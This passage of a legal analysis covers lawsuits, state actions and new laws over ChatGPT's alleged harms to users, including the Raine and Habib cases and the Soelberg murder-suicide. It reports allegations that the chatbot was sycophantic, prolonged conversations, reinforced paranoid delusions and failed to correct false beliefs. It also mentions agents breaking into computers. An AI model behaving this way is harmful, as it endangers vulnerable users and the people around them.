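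The claimants object to the whole relationship that ChatGPT offers as well as to individual replies. Their petition, attached to the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, efforts to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Several of these features are useful. A chatbot without memory, for example, would be worse at helping with a long project. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimants may therefore have to show how OpenAI could have reduced the danger while keeping the benefits.

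On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate what had become twelve cases, now called Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage the questions the cases share, but the cases stay separate and each family still has to prove its own facts. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents another victim's estate, opposed it. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines had sued months before anyone else, so they had the most to lose from waiting.

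By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI calls it, "a software-based service". Courts have disagreed on the same question about social media. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge chose to examine such platforms feature by feature. If OpenAI wins the argument, the strict liability claims may fail, but a claimant can still bring a negligence claim over a service.

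OpenAI might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most civil claims over content that other people provide. Social media companies have often won with this defense, but it fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI would have a slightly better argument than OpenAI, since its users write many of the characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

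One of the newer suits will test OpenAI's recent safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced parental controls and new mental-health tests. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him into philosophy unprompted. The family also alleges that, about a month before his death, he told ChatGPT he was suicidal. If so, the company had a clear warning as well as the subtler change in his beliefs.

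### When the victim is someone else

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking with GPT-4o over several months. The complaints allege that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him, and that its memory of earlier conversations deepened his psychosis.

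The two deaths led to separate suits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court in early December 2025. Later that month Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. Both estates claim design defect, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and violations of California's unfair competition law.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the state proceedings. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. A federal court may give way to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything. Both cases can therefore go ahead, but he did not rule on whether OpenAI is liable.

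Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports Seeborg's view that deciding whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions would not necessarily settle whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. He added that failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known, and that the company may have understood the danger to a user differently from the danger to a user's mother.

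Adams's case doesn't allege that she was the one using ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how its terms of use could bind her. A warning on her son's screen might not have protected her. The design claim seems to fit her case better than the warning claim, because a chatbot that didn't reinforce his paranoia would have been safer for them both.

The defence has a particular advantage when a user harms someone else, because a company may have no general duty to control what its customers do. OpenAI made a similar argument in federal court after a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. This position is reasonable when a user hides his plans, but less convincing when the chatbot has spent months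 helping a user identify enemies.

Soelberg's case also shows a weakness in OpenAI's old division of work. The company's reviewers looked for users who planned to hurt others. According to the estates, Soelberg wrote as though he were in danger, so a reviewer looking for threats could have taken him for a frightened victim. A clinician would be more likely to ask what he might do to protect himself.

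### What state and federal officials are investigating

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they sued separately, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they allege that the company claimed, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. Some complaints extend beyond psychological harm to children's data, tax advice and autonomous agents that break into computers.

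In a deception case, a state can prove that OpenAI misled parents without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular child's death, but it has to show what OpenAI promised and why the promise was misleading. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the minimum ages of 12 and 13 that it gave for its app. They also argue that whistleblowers had made the dangers clear to the company.

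In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots, monitor their effects on children and teenagers, and make money from users' engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The questions were a good way to find out whether the people who set growth targets ever saw the results of safety tests.

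### The first companion-chatbot laws

New York and California passed laws in 2025 that apply before anyone has been hurt. New York's is Article 47 of its General Business Law, and California's is Senate Bill 243.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol with reasonable efforts to detect such messages from users and refer them to crisis services | A published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing such content, including referrals to crisis services |
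| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | At the start of use and at least every three hours | Where a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also every three hours, with advice to take a break |
| Sexual content | No specific rule | Reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from known minors |
| Reporting | None | Annual reports to the state's suicide-prevention office, including the number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
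| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |

The California and New York laws both define a companion chatbot by what it does, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't exempt just because its maker sells it for other purposes. California's definition includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which seems to describe ChatGPT. New York's refers to a system designed to simulate such a relationship, which gives OpenAI more room to argue that ChatGPT isn't covered.

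Neither law requires a company to detect delusions. Brooks talked with ChatGPT for an average of 14 hours a day, so under New York's rule he might have received four or five reminders daily that it wasn't human. He already knew that but needed to hear that his formula was wrong, which neither law would have required ChatGPT to tell him.

New York's maximum penalty for one continuous violation is about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a company the size of OpenAI. Private suits under California's law could cost far more if many users were affected, though each plaintiff would have to show an actual injury.

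The laws at least require a company to have a working procedure for suicide and self-harm, so somebody has to write it and keep it running. They don't require one for psychosis or emotional reliance, and a company that reorganises its teams could lose track of those harms again.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Courts can hold a company liable without deciding which of its teams should have acted. The law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge, so OpenAI can't escape a claim by showing that its researchers understood emotional reliance while its product managers chose the model. A gap in responsibility between teams may help a claimant prove negligence, because a reasonable company with hundreds of millions of users would arguably have put somebody in charge of the risk.

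A company may still have to pay more if its managers overruled a warning than if nobody handled the risk. In cases of malice, oppression or fraud, California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Consciously disregarding people's safety can count as malice. To win punitive damages from a corporation, the claimant must link that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. A claimant could rarely meet this standard by showing that nobody was assigned the risk, but might by showing that a senior executive read a warning and dismissed it.

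This makes some unanswered questions about OpenAI legally important, including who read the Slack channel where staff discussed sycophancy and what Altman's colleagues told him about the strange emails of March 2025. Lyons already alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety protocols before launching GPT-4o.

Claimants can look for answers through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Chambers warns that even companies that eventually win may have to disclose their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. The public may not see these, since a case can settle before the evidence comes out at trial.

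### Does liability discourage companies from looking for harm?

A company that investigates a danger and publishes the results gives its opponents material they might never have found, so a cynical lawyer might advise it not to study its users at all. Garcia used Google's caution against it in her lawsuit, citing its refusal to release the founders' chatbot and its employees' worry that users would read too much meaning into a model's words. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in.

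Ignorance is a poor legal strategy because it is no defence to a design-defect claim, and after the publicity of 2025 chatbot companies can't easily say that delusions were unforeseeable. Records can also help a defendant, and OpenAI relies on Adam Raine's chats in its defence.

The greater danger is that companies will investigate but avoid writing down what they find. A tester who expects to be questioned in court has a reason to be vague. Vague warnings are easier to overrule, as happened in April 2025.

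John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues more broadly that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm, because courts see the people who were hurt and not those who benefited. Chatbots do seem to help many distressed people, so discouraging them could do harm. However, under the risk-benefit test, a jury can consider those benefits, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that a company can make a chatbot safer without withdrawing it.

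The law gives companies uneven protection when they make a product safer after someone is harmed. In federal court, a claimant generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default two days after Soelberg and his mother, Adams, died. Adams's estate might therefore be able to use the change as evidence of a defect in state court, while Soelberg's estate might not in federal court. Companies would have less reason to delay a fix if both courts excluded this kind of evidence.

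Hospitals face a similar problem, and American law protects many of their internal reviews of medical errors from use in malpractice suits, though the family can still get the patient's records. Lawmakers could give chatbot companies the same protection for studies of delusion and dependence if the companies gave the full results to a regulator. Chat logs, launch decisions and warnings to executives should stay open to discovery so that a company can't hide an overruled warning by labelling it research.
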